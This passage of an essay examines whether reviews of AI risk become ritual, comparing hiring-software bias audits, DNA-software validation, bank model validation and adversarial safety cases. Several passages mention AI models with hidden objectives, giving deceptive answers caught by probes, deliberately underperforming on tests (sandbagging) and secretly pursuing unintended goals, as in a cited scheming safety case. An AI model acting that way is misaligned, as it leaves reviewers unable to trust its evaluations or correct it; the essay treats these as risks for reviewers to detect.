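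Their conclusion is also narrower than their title suggests. They accept that behavioural tests can show that a dangerous capability is present and can support claims about bias or robustness, but they want reviewers to look inside the model for hidden objectives. They cite an experiment in which linear probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, caught 95–99% of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Reviewers who see only a model's answers cannot run such a probe.

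The second premise, that reviewers examine documents and procedures, holds for auditors of any large organisation and for some AI reviews. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) apply Power's idea of making things auditable to AI. They describe how, under the EU's AI Act, outside bodies assess some high-risk systems by examining technical documentation and development procedures, though these bodies may also test the system. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines only documents, scoring twelve developers' published safety policies against 65 criteria. A developer could raise its score just by publishing better promises, whether or not it kept them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study which found that AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on measures such as watermarking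 AI-generated content and worst on protecting their models' weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy a model.

But the premise is too sweeping, because AI risk reviewers such as METR and government institutes also run tests. Checking procedures is not always an evasion either. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), Manheim, Martin and colleagues warn against safety washing but still want auditors to look harder at how developers build their systems, because some faults, such as tampered training data, may be invisible in the finished model. They object to fixed standards, citing AutoGPT, which programmers released in early 2023. It linked copies of a text-writing model to pursue plans with many steps, which no earlier audit of the model had tested for. Manheim and colleagues support their case with examples like this one and did not study how reviews turned out.

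### Whether developers learn to pass

The third premise restates Power's point that people reshape their work to suit an audit, and it could apply to anybody who faces one. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, built a mathematical model of how it might happen with AI. A vendor chooses how open to be about its system and how much harm to prevent. Customers require a minimum level of openness. Going beyond it costs money and makes it easier to catch the vendor out, so the vendor stops at the minimum. The amount of harm it prevents is then

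*e* = (penalty / cost of prevention) × (*H* + Δ)

up to the point where no harm remains. Here *H* is the vendor's exposure to enforcement through its own disclosures and its customers' monitoring, and Δ is the exposure that independent audits add. Customers who would find it expensive to switch vendors have less reason to monitor, which lowers *H*.

In the worked example, the chance of harm starts at 0.6. With high switching costs and no independent audits, the vendor reduces it only to 0.37, although removing it entirely would be best for society. Lower switching costs reduce it to 0.27, and adding strong audit rights reduces it to zero. Burnat and Davidson chose these numbers for illustration. The model also assumes that independent auditors produce evidence against bad vendors. An auditor who passed everybody would have a Δ of zero, and the equation doesn't determine which kind of auditor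 a developer will get. So the model shows that a rational vendor may do the visible minimum, and that competent audits would change this, but it cannot show that AI risk review is a ritual.

Evidence on actual documents is mixed. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems for how fully they gave the context a reader would need. Developers and outside evaluators wrote the reports between 2023 and 2025. On a scale from 0 to 2, the reports averaged 0.56 for stating their assumptions, 0.35 for describing the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for explaining how the evaluators were chosen and paid. A reader could rarely tell whether a reassuring result came from an independent expert with full access or from a hurried test by someone with a stake in the outcome.

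That is bad, but it isn't what we would expect if the premise were right and developers were learning to write documents that pass. Later reports should then look more complete, but on Staufer and colleagues' scores the ten earliest average 0.87 and the ten latest 0.86. The sample is small and mixes many organisations, and the scores measure completeness, not the quality of the tests. Still, the reports look more like the work of people nobody had required to explain themselves than like documents polished to pass review.

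### Who gains from a pass

Developers want to pass review, and reviewers who depend on them for fees or access have a reason to oblige, as in accounting. Governments may want AI investment, and international competition over AI adds a pressure that most auditors never face. Seth and Sankarapu group this competition with companies' hurry to release products and the convenience of simple tests, which together create an "incentive gradient" that they say favours superficial evidence. They present this gradient as a reason to expect the problem to last, not as a proven cause.

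The premise overlooks people who lose when a review passes a dangerous system. An insurer who covers the system pays if it causes an accident, and a minister who vouched for it may lose office. Developers also do not always treat outside review as an easy source of reassurance. California's SB-1047 bill would have required third-party determinations of safety. After the governor vetoed it, legislators passed SB-53, which relies on disclosure and incident reports. According to Seth and Sankarapu, the industry welcomed the flexibility. Companies may simply have disliked the cost of outside review, but they would have had less reason to prefer SB-53 if they had expected every review to be a formality.

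### New York's audits of hiring software

The critics' best evidence comes from people who have read the audits. New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools to screen or score applicants must have an independent auditor check the tool every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants that it uses the tool. The auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the group selected at the highest rate. If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but the city does not require any particular ratio.

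For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The remaining employers may not have broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers them. Two companies with identical software can reach different answers if only one gives the software's score more weight than anything else. The city acts only on complaints, and an outsider cannot tell whom to complain about. An employer with bad results also has a motive not to publish them, since they could invite a discrimination case that costs far more than the city's fines.

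Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, which can greatly change the impact ratio. If the example above had 50 more applicants of unknown sex, and all were women whom the tool rejected, the tool would have selected 40 of 150 women, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. When Gerchick and colleagues made the same extreme assumption for each group in turn, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that applicants with missing data resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

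About one in six reports used "test data" instead of records of real applicants. Some auditors generated the applicants' scores at random. An audit of random scores is a ritual review in the strictest sense, because its result would be the same no matter what the hiring tool did.

The prescribed statistic can also fail when the data are good. For tools that score applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (2023), a critique of the city's formulas, shows that this comparison can miss bias elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1. If the 20 highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those 20, no woman gets an interview.

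The auditors did report unfavorable results, though. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, and the employer or vendor published it anyway. The problem was that nobody had to act on these results. *Auditing Work* (2024), which draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concluded that the city had failed to create an effective auditing regime.

### Audits of DNA software

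Crime laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to interpret DNA samples that may come from several people. The software reports how many times more probable the DNA evidence is if the suspect contributed to the sample than if someone else did. US laboratories have to test the software before using it in criminal cases. In 2020, a standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published a standard for these tests, ASB 018.

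Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, treat these tests as audits. They checked five public reports, more than 280 pages in all, against every "shall" requirement for laboratories in the standard, and found that all five could count as compliant. They then compared the reports with the standard's purpose, which is to establish which kinds of sample the software is reliable enough to be used on. At every stage, from the choice of samples to the write-up, they found practices that fell short of that purpose.

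For example, before running the software, an analyst has to estimate how many people's DNA is in the sample, and a wrong estimate can spoil the result. Two laboratories gave the software the true number, which nobody knows in a real case. Analysts at a New York City laboratory made their own estimates, which were too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples, and in several of these the software missed somebody whose DNA was present. In tests at the Maryland State Police laboratory, the software wrongly implicated up to 1.3% of the people who had not contributed to a sample and missed up to 16% of those who had. The laboratory reported that the software had performed "as expected", but had not said what error rate would be too high. None of the five reports called any error unacceptable or ruled out a type of sample because of one.

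This kind of compliance is a clear case of means–ends decoupling. It is possible because the standard requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of a wrong estimate, which commits them to very little.

The study has limits. Jin and colleagues read the standard as permissively as they could, and an accreditor might be stricter. All five reports concern one product, STRmix, which about 90 US laboratories use, and only one report claims to meet the standard. Three were finished before the standard existed. This also counts against the standard, because if laboratories can meet it with tests they have already done, they can adopt it without changing anything.

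### Whether confidence outran safety

These two cases show that a pass can mean little, but they are weaker evidence that anyone was fooled. Gerchick and colleagues found some overblown claims. One news outlet reported that the New York law required companies to prove their software was "free from racial and gender bias". A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening was "not influenced by any biases", although the public summary apparently did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor stated whether tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

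But the researchers did not measure whether applicants or employers trusted the audited tools more. Later press coverage said that the law had "largely failed", so any comfort journalists took from it did not last.

Court rulings are slightly better evidence, because judges have to act on what they believe. In one US case, according to Jin and colleagues, the court found that the genotyping software complied with the relevant standards and counted this in favour of admitting the evidence. But in two others, judges excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had validated. A validation study that sets a limit can therefore protect a defendant. The last premise remains a reasonable suspicion, for AI and for audits generally, until somebody measures confidence and safety together.

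### How far a broader review escapes

Defenders of AI risk review reply that a risk reviewer can challenge the developer's whole argument, whereas New York's auditors calculated a prescribed ratio and the laboratories worked through a list of requirements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes reviews of this kind, in which auditors see confidential material, interview staff and choose their own criteria instead of accepting the company's.

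This answers much of the New York evidence. A reviewer who must judge whether an argument is sound, and not just calculate a ratio, can object that random scores prove nothing or that too much data is missing. They can also ask about matters the city left out, such as disability.

The freedom to attack an argument is less useful without the means to do it. Brundage and colleagues rank audits on four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches only the first, where auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. Reviews may also become more like New York's as they multiply, since a template is the quickest way to get new auditors working. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise".

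A pass from a hostile reviewer can also be weak evidence. A reviewer who cannot tell whether a model has hidden objectives might reject nearly every argument that depends on the model having none. If this reviewer passes 10% of sound arguments and 9% of unsound ones, a pass raises confidence that an argument is sound from 80% to only about 82%, hardly more than a pass from the lenient reviewer did. Refusing to approve may be wise when a mistake would be catastrophic, but a pass means little unless the reviewer can tell good arguments from bad ones.

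The DNA audits are harder for the defenders to explain because the laboratories were not following a narrow template. The standard let them choose the samples, decide how many were enough and define failure, and they used that freedom to set easy tests. A laboratory testing a product it wants to use has little reason to look for faults, and some reports suggest that the software's developers did part of the testing. Jin and colleagues recommend giving defence lawyers a say in writing such standards, because defence lawyers gain from finding flaws.

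## What the record of bank model validation shows

Bank validators can criticise any part of a model, unlike New York's auditors, and they usually find out later how accurate its estimates were, unlike reviewers of catastrophic AI risk. If review often turns into ritual even in banks, it will be hard to argue that AI developers will do better.

### More models than validators

Risk.net, a trade publication, surveyed 44 banks for *Model Risk Benchmarking* (2026). Some model risk teams oversee between 25 and 74 models, while one of the largest US banks has between 2,500 and 4,999. The teams reported a growing workload, much of it from AI, but flat resources. In *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*, an article from the same study, banks complained that they were spending scarce resources on models of limited importance. Many banks also had no written plan for the failure of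 a Tier 1 (highest-risk) model. They checked these models thoroughly before use, but some, including a few large lenders, improvised when a model later breached its limits.

Other surveys found the same shortage. RMA (2024), a US association of bank risk managers, surveyed 100 senior risk leaders. Banks with more than $250 billion in assets had an average of 115 people validating models and wanted 18 more. A quarter of all the banks surveyed validated their highest-risk models every year, half every two years, and a quarter less often. ProSight (2026), whose published summary gives no sample size, found that banks of every size were short of staff and that about 30% did not validate their lowest-risk models.

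Deloitte's *Scaling model risk management to facilitate responsible growth leveraging advanced technology* (2025) surveyed 87 banks in Europe, the Middle East and South Africa. They validated 39% of their models every year, but 27% every five years, only once or never. Six of the large banks had more than 1,000 models each, and the largest inventory had 3,774, yet 84% of large banks had fewer than 100 validators. According to McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI*, European banks carried out over 10% more validations than a year earlier, and about 80% expected the number of models needing validation to keep rising.

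Some of these organisations profit from a shortage of validators. Deloitte and McKinsey sell advice on managing model risk, and the ProSight consortium that ran its survey validates models for banks. Risk.net sells subscriptions rather than validations, but most of the people who answer such surveys are risk managers, who would run the larger teams they say they need.

The shortage is still plausible, because a small gap between the validations due and the staff to do them adds up. Suppose a bank has 3,000 models and validates each one every three years, so 1,000 validations fall due each year. If its 40 validators can each do 20 thorough validations a year, they finish 800, and the backlog grows by 200 a year, reaching 600 after three years.

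Hiring ten more validators would solve the problem. If the bank won't pay for them, the head of validation can cut the time for each review by a fifth so that each validator completes 25 reviews, lengthen the validation cycle to three years and nine months, or stop validating 600 low-risk models.

These choices differ in how many faults they let through. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 models due each year have a serious fault, and a thorough validation catches 80% of such faults. If the validators skip 200 models at random, they will examine about 40 of the faulty ones and catch 32. Hurrying through all 1,000 would catch more if a hurried review still catches over 64% of faults. If the validators instead skip 200 low-risk models, and only two of those are faulty, thorough reviews of the rest would catch about 38.

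A bank can find more problems with fewer reviews if it knows which models are low-risk. The size of its backlog is a poor guide to how well it is doing. Managers can see that something is wrong from a list of 600 overdue validations, but 1,000 hurried validations would not appear on that list because they were completed.

### Scarcity or ritual

A backlog on its own shows only that validators are short of time. They may be doing excellent work on the models they reach. A critic who wants to show that validation is a ritual needs evidence of behaviour that a shortage of time cannot explain, and the surveys contain some.

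One example is that banks review models of little importance. A team that was short of time and cared mainly about catching errors would cut these reviews first. Banks may have kept doing them because examiners expected to see them. In *Regulatory blitz weakening model risk management, say banks*, an older Risk.net article, a banker complained of a "tremendous focus on form and not much focus on substance". Bankers have an interest in criticizing regulation, but the complaint fits this pattern.

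Validators' findings also do not always lead to action. Only 40% of respondents to ProSight's survey said their bank would pause a model if a review produced a severe enough finding. Just 2% said that vendors explained the black-box parts of their models very or extremely well, yet 96% had not ended any vendor relationship over such failings in three years. Switching off a model takes very little of a validator's time. A bank can have good reasons not to do it, as it may have no substitute for a model it needs every day, but those reasons don't depend on how many validators it employs.

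Almost 90% of the banks surveyed by RMA had found problems through their regular reviews, and 68% had sometimes followed a review with an immediate full validation. Reviewers who approved everything without looking would not produce these figures. However, many of the problems could have been trivial, and the surveys did not measure whether validated models forecast better than unvalidated ones.

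The signs are worse for the newest systems. Human review is by far the most common way banks control AI, with 71% using it in ProSight's survey. But WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls* reports that only one in five banks in the Risk.net study used tools to monitor whether the human reviewers of generative AI were effective. In WatersTechnology's *A third of banks do not maintain logs for GenAI models*, a single specialist lender said it kept and reviewed a complete record of its systems' prompts and responses. About half the banks kept logs, but mainly for auditors or to investigate problems after they occurred.

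### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

The surveys rely on what banks say about themselves. Official inquiries have had access to the emails.

In early 2012, traders at JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office built up positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The positions were so large that other traders nicknamed the man behind them the London Whale. Losses passed $6 billion by the end of the year, according to the Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board Should Enhance Its Supervisory Processes* (2014). The bank still earned $21.3 billion that year.

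One limit on the JPMorgan traders' risk depended on a value-at-risk (VaR) model. VaR estimates the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only about five trading days in 100. JPMorgan's standard version averaged the losses on the worst 33 of the previous 264 trading days. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) describes how the traders' office replaced its model with one that gave lower figures.

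The request came from the trading side. Javier Martin-Artajo, who oversaw the traders, gave the job to Patrick Hagan, an analyst who worked with them and had never designed a VaR model. Hagan built it in about two months and later said he had been under a lot of pressure. The bank had told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital a bank must hold. In December 2011, Martin-Artajo sent the head of the office a plan to cut them by $13 billion, more than half of it by changing models.

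The traders did have a case against the old model. Losses should have exceeded its estimate on 12 or 13 days a year, but according to Hagan they had not done so once in the previous year. If each of 250 trading days carried an independent 5% chance, the probability of a year with no such losses would be about one in 370,000. The old model probably did overstate the risk of the positions the office held in 2011, which was a good reason to want a better model but not evidence that Hagan's was better.

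In January 2012, the office broke its VaR limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million for four days. Risk managers told senior executives that a new model would soon cut the office's VaR by 44%. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and the bank's chief risk officer approved a temporary limit of $140 million while the bank waited for the model. Martin-Artajo told Hagan to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation".

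The Model Review Group, part of the bank's risk division, had to approve the model. It found mathematical and operational problems. Hagan was entering trading data into spreadsheets by hand each day, which the group described as "error prone". The group asked for plans to fix the faults, but nobody set deadlines, the office never completed the plans, and the group did not check whether it had. The group also never compared the new model's results with the old one's, although the bank normally ran two models side by side for several months. It did little back-testing because the office lacked the data.

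The group approved the model on 30 January, and the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. Hagan, who had seen the new model give figures about 20% lower, mouthed "wow" when investigators later told him the size of the drop. The reviewers had missed an unapproved component and a calculation error that probably halved the measured volatility. Since VaR rises roughly in proportion to volatility, that error might explain much of the fall. A side-by-side comparison would have given someone a reason to look for it.

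The office's VaR limit stayed at $95 million, although someone had recommended lowering it to $70 million to match the new model. The portfolio grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion by the end of March, and the office did not break its limit again. On 6 April the new model put the office's VaR at $68 million, while the old model would have put it at $192 million. The bank went back to the old model in May.

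The validators therefore knew that the model was unreliable, though they did not know about its worst error. They had formal authority to refuse approval, but staff had already agreed by email to start using the model before the review was finished if the January tests looked all right. JPMorgan's own inquiry found some evidence that the group had rushed under pressure, and that this may have made it more willing to overlook the faults. According to CFO, a finance magazine, the inquiry also found that some risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the office.

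This review was only partly a ritual. The group found real faults in the model but passed it anyway, so its verdict apparently did not depend on the model's quality. The group had the expertise for effective challenge but not the standing. A better review could also have changed the outcome. OCC officials told the Subcommittee that without the hurried approval, the traders would have had to reduce their risk.

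Another warning came from a separate measure, which estimates losses over a year of severe market stress. At the end of February, it indicated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion. A risk manager in the office dismissed the figure as "garbage". The estimate was close to the eventual loss, which may have been partly luck, but it was a reason to investigate.

The bank's supervisors were a second line of review. The OCC received emails about the new model and asked no questions. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York planned examinations of the office in 2008 and 2010, and another Federal Reserve team recommended one in 2009, but none took place. The Federal Reserve's inspector general attributed this partly to a lack of staff and to competing demands. It also found that New York's examiners never discussed their plans with the OCC, which might have done the work instead. Limited resources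 explain the skipped examinations better than they explain the failure to contact the OCC. The inspector general declined to predict whether any of the examinations would have caught the weaknesses behind the losses.

### Silicon Valley Bank's deposits

Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had used deposits from technology companies to buy long-dated bonds. Such bonds lose value when interest rates rise. A bank can withstand this loss if its depositors stay and accept low interest, so a model of interest-rate risk needs an assumption about how long they will stay.

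That assumption has a large effect. Imagine a bank with $100 billion of bonds that lose 6% of their value when interest rates rise by one percentage point. If the bank assumes that depositors will stay for about three years, the same rise adds roughly $3 billion to the value of its low-interest deposits, leaving a net loss of $3 billion. If it assumes five years, the gain is about $5 billion and the net loss only $1 billion, even though its bonds and deposits are the same.

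In April 2022, after Silicon Valley Bank's model showed that the bank had broken its own limit on long-term interest-rate risk, managers changed the model to assume that deposits would last longer. This removed the breach without reducing the risk. The Federal Reserve's review of the bank's failure, led by vice chair Michael Barr, found the change poorly supported because deposits had grown quickly, the bank had little history to go on, and depositors tend to leave sooner when rates rise.

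The bank's own risk staff were badly placed to resist because the bank had no chief risk officer for most of the rest of that year. Its supervisors had legal powers that JPMorgan's validators lacked. Late in 2022 they found that the bank's interest-rate simulations were unreliable, and they were planning to downgrade its rating for this risk, but the bank failed first. The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that its supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's vulnerabilities and had not done enough about those they did identify. These judgments had left the bank "well-rated", according to Barr's review as quoted in PBS's *Fed faults Silicon Valley Bank executives, itself in bank failure*, so anyone who relied on the rating got false assurance.

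At both banks, a risk limit stopped working because managers changed the model that measured the risk. Any threshold has this weakness if the regulated party can redesign the measurement it depends on. Reviewers noticed problems with both models, but neither bank reduced its risk in time.

### Two tests of approved models

Two failures cannot show how validation usually performs, because inquiries are held after disasters. The European Central Bank (ECB) and a group of economists have studied larger numbers of models and reached rather different conclusions about what review can do.

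Between 2016 and 2021 the ECB carried out a targeted review of the internal models that large euro-area banks use to calculate their capital requirements. The banks' own validators had already checked these models, and supervisors had approved them. The ECB's 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks produced more than 5,000 findings, many of them serious. Banks had to correct the faults, and in the meantime the ECB often limited how they could use a model or made them add a margin to its results. The review raised the banks' risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12%. At an illustrative capital requirement of 10%, the banks would need €27.5 billion more capital to absorb losses.

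This is strong evidence against the broadest version of the audit-society critique. The reviewers examined the models themselves, found faults and made banks pay heavily for them, which a purely ceremonial inspection would not have done.

The ECB's review is weaker evidence that the models became accurate. The investigators mostly checked the models against the rules and the ECB's guidance, not against new data on defaults, and a bank can satisfy both and still forecast badly. But extra capital makes a bank safer whether or not its forecasts improve. The review also reflects poorly on the earlier approvals. If they had been thorough, the ECB's teams should have found much less to correct.

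In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), the economists Behn, Haselmann and Vig compared the estimates from approved models with actual defaults. From 2007, German banks could use their own estimates of default risk to set their capital requirements, once the supervisor had approved their models. Lower estimates meant lower requirements. Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so for several years the same bank had some loans under its own models and others under the older rules, which did not depend on its estimates. The economists could therefore compare the two groups during the same recession.

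The paper found that banks systematically understated the risk of loans under the approved models, and that banks with more to gain understated it more. Its 2016 version estimated the shortfall at 0.5 to 1 percentage point. For 10,000 loans with a predicted default rate of 2%, that means 250 to 300 defaults instead of 200. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans under the new system, which suggests that their lending staff knew about the risk that the official estimates left out.

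A model could therefore have a supervisor's approval and still be biased in the bank's favour. The economists could detect this bias because they had data on the defaults and a comparison group that had gone through the same bad years. A supervisor approving a model in 2007 had neither, and was in much the same position as a reviewer of catastrophic AI risk.

The two studies don't contradict each other. The German supervisors were approving models for entry into a new system, while the ECB sent teams back years later to re-examine models already in use and could raise capital requirements immediately or soon after. The ECB reviews also covered other countries and a later period, so the comparison can't show which differences explain the better result. But it does suggest that critics and defenders may both be right about the reviews they have in mind.

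### The regulators' retreat in 2026

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and its partner agencies issued less demanding guidance for banks. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and to smaller ones only if their models are unusually important or complex. Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from the guidance, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to "unsafe or unsound practices". A bank may need only to list the models it considers immaterial and watch for changes. Banks may also use a model before validation is complete if, for example, they have an urgent business need, provided they give more attention to its limitations and put suitable controls on it.

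On one reading, this means less box-ticking. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it were law, and many people in the industry thought it too prescriptive. A bank that no longer has to validate trivial models can spend the time on important ones. In the invented bank with 3,000 models, dropping 600 low-risk ones would stop the backlog from growing without any new hires.

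On the other reading, it means less challenge. The American Banker commentary *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) recalls that before the 2008 crisis banks relied on models that were confidently wrong, without enough independent challenge. Validators get some of their standing from the regulator. A validator who can tell the head of trading that an examiner will object does not have to win the argument on its merits. The exception for urgent needs is also worrying, because the traders at JPMorgan would surely have said that theirs was urgent. A softer approach has also gone wrong at the Federal Reserve before. Bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* notes that Barr listed a shift in supervisory policy that reduced standards among the main reasons supervision of the bank had failed.

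The two failures support the second reading less than they seem to. The 2011 guidance was nine months old when JPMorgan approved its VaR model, and it was still in force when Silicon Valley Bank lengthened the assumed duration of its deposits. Both banks had far more than $30 billion in assets. The stricter guidance did not give JPMorgan's validators the standing to reject the model, nor did it make Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors act sooner.

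The power that supervisors have kept is more of a concern. The OCC called JPMorgan's management of its VaR models an "unsafe and unsound banking practice" in November 2012, after the bank had lost $6 billion. Supervisors can use this power earlier, but it is much easier to prove that a practice is unsafe after it has caused a loss. A bank with $2.4 trillion in assets can absorb a loss of that size and learn from it, but reviewers of catastrophic AI risk would need the authority to act on an argument's weaknesses alone, without waiting for a loss.

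Which reading is right depends on what banks do with the time they save. ProSight's 2026 survey, conducted before the new guidance came out, found that about three-quarters of banks fully validated their Tier 1 models at least every two years. If the guidance mostly removes box-ticking, that share should rise as banks stop validating their least important models. If validation of Tier 1 models declines too, banks will have used the guidance to cut costs. *Model risk managers see growing regulatory divergence* reports that most banks in the Risk.net study expect supervisors to ease their scrutiny in the US and tighten it in Europe. In a few years, researchers could compare how well models in the two regions predicted defaults.

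## The argument that adversarial review works without outcome data

Defenders of AI risk review argue that a competent reader can often see that an argument has a gap, or that its evidence has little to do with its conclusion, without knowing how things turned out. They generalise from mistakes like the calculation error in JPMorgan's value-at-risk model. The error was there in January 2012, and a reviewer who checked the arithmetic could have caught it before the traders took on more risk and the bank lost $6 billion.

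Defenders of adversarial review think it helps in four ways. Developers have to write down assumptions they would otherwise leave unstated. Reviewers then look for reasons the argument might fail. Developers who expect this scrutiny fix or withdraw weak arguments before submitting anything. The written record also lets other people hold developers to their assumptions later.

All of this can happen without a catastrophe, but it requires reviewers who can recognise a bad argument and whose objections have consequences for the developer. This is roughly what bank regulators mean by "effective challenge".

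### Getting the assumptions onto paper

A developer that publishes a table of test scores and then releases its model has left most of its argument unstated. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) writes out the missing parts for one claim, that a model is not capable enough to pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. It breaks this claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough for evidence to support it directly. One of the narrowest claims might be that the model scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice on a set of tasks.

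Each step from one level of the argument to the next comes with a "side-claim", which states what must be true for the step to work. If the developer lists the kinds of attack and argues that each is under control, the side-claim is that the list is complete. If the developer uses test tasks in place of real attacks, the side-claim is that the tasks resemble those attacks.

To make safety arguments more rigorous, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose in *Assurance 2.0* that every step be deductive where possible, meaning that the broader claim must be true if the narrower claims and the side-claim are true. "No attacker in our study succeeded" only suggests that attackers will fail. To make the step deductive, the developer would have to add that the attackers in the study were at least as skilled and persistent as any the system will face. The developer may not believe this, and may never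 have considered it before the notation required them to state it.

Writing an assumption down gives a reviewer a specific claim to challenge, though it does not make the assumption true. It also lets two people who disagree about whether a system is safe find out which sentence they disagree about.

### Looking for defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt an argument. *Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) distinguishes three types, using the example of a manufacturer who claims that the key markings on a medical device are unambiguous. The manufacturer's evidence is that experts reviewed the design and found no ambiguity. A rebutting defeater is a counterexample to the claim, such as a user who misread a key. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, for instance that the experts reviewed an older design. An undercutting defeater is a reason to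 doubt that the evidence, even if true, supports the claim. For example, the experts may have found nothing because they reviewed the design badly.

Goodenough and colleagues take their theory of confidence from Francis Bacon. They hold that confidence in a claim should rise only as people eliminate reasons for doubting it, so a successful test adds no confidence until someone says which doubt it removes. In the keypad example, the manufacturer has eliminated four of six doubts, which Goodenough and colleagues write as 4|6. The manufacturer has not yet shown that its trials used typical users or typical conditions.

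The notation isn't a probability, although it looks like one. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that the theory does not define how much confidence should rise with each doubt removed. A manufacturer could remove five trivial doubts, leave the fatal one and score 5|6. The score is more useful as a list of unfinished work, and Goodenough and colleagues themselves care more about which doubts remain than about the total.

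Searching for doubts can also lead developers to change the system. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, treat a safety case as open until its authors have dealt with every doubt. They can refute a doubt, or accept it as a residual risk and explain why the risk is small enough to tolerate. If a doubt turns out to be justified and serious, they have to change the argument and possibly the system. For example, a developer whose content filter fails on requests in Welsh has to fix the filter or stop claiming that it works.

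Developers are badly placed to run this search on their own work. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes writing a safety case as motivated reasoning, because the writers set out to show that their system is safe. The paper proposes appointing opponents who want to find flaws, as a prosecutor opposes a defence lawyer, so that the two sides' biases largely cancel out. This works in court partly because each side can call its own witnesses. A prosecutor who saw only documents chosen by the defence would correct much less of the defence's bias.

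The best evidence that adversarial review finds problems comes from the software company BlackBerry QNX. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) describes how the company prepared safety arguments for its operating system six times between 2010 and 2016, satisfying the certification auditors each time. For the 2018 certification, the company asked its engineers to argue that the system was unsafe. They found more than 20 problems that everyone had missed, some in the software and some in the way the company worked. The company fixed the trivial ones at once, but the slower repairs led to 13 formal requests to the certification body.

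One of the problems concerned an automated check that programmers had to run on new code. In earlier years, the company had asked programmers whether they were following this rule, and they had said yes. When it asked whether they could think of a time they had not, some said they did not always publish fresh results after revising their code. This had bothered them for some time but had never seemed serious enough to report.

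This is the company's own account, it has no comparison group, and any fresh review might have found some of the same problems. The engineers also worked for QNX, so the case is weak evidence about outside reviewers. But it shows that people can find real faults by looking for doubts, without an accident to guide them. Critics of auditing can also cite it, because the earlier auditors had certified the product without finding these faults.

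### A worked example: "it failed our tests"

Imagine that a developer says its model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, because the model failed the company's tests. A friendly reviewer might check the scores and agree. A hostile one would ask what else has to be true, and the argument would get longer:

- The model failed the tests.
- The testers drew out everything the model can do.
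- A model that could help a novice would have passed.
- Users will get the version that the testers used.
- Users will not add tools that make the model more capable.

The developer had stated only the first of these. All the others need evidence of their own.

Testers can underestimate a model's ability by giving up too soon. If a model completes a task on 2% of attempts, ten attempts have an 82% chance of all failing, while an attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 98% chance of at least one success. So the reviewer will want to know how many attempts the testers made, what instructions and extra training they gave the model, and whether a second team, rewarded for success, could do better. More attempts would not help if the model were failing on purpose, which is called sandbagging. The developer would need other evidence to rule that out.

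Google DeepMind published a real safety case of this form, claiming that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend, because it lacked the necessary stealth and awareness of its own situation. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) searched it for defeaters, or reasons the argument might fail. They listed weak elicitation among the doubts DeepMind had raised but not resolved. If testers do not draw out a model's full ability, a failed test may show only the least the model can do.

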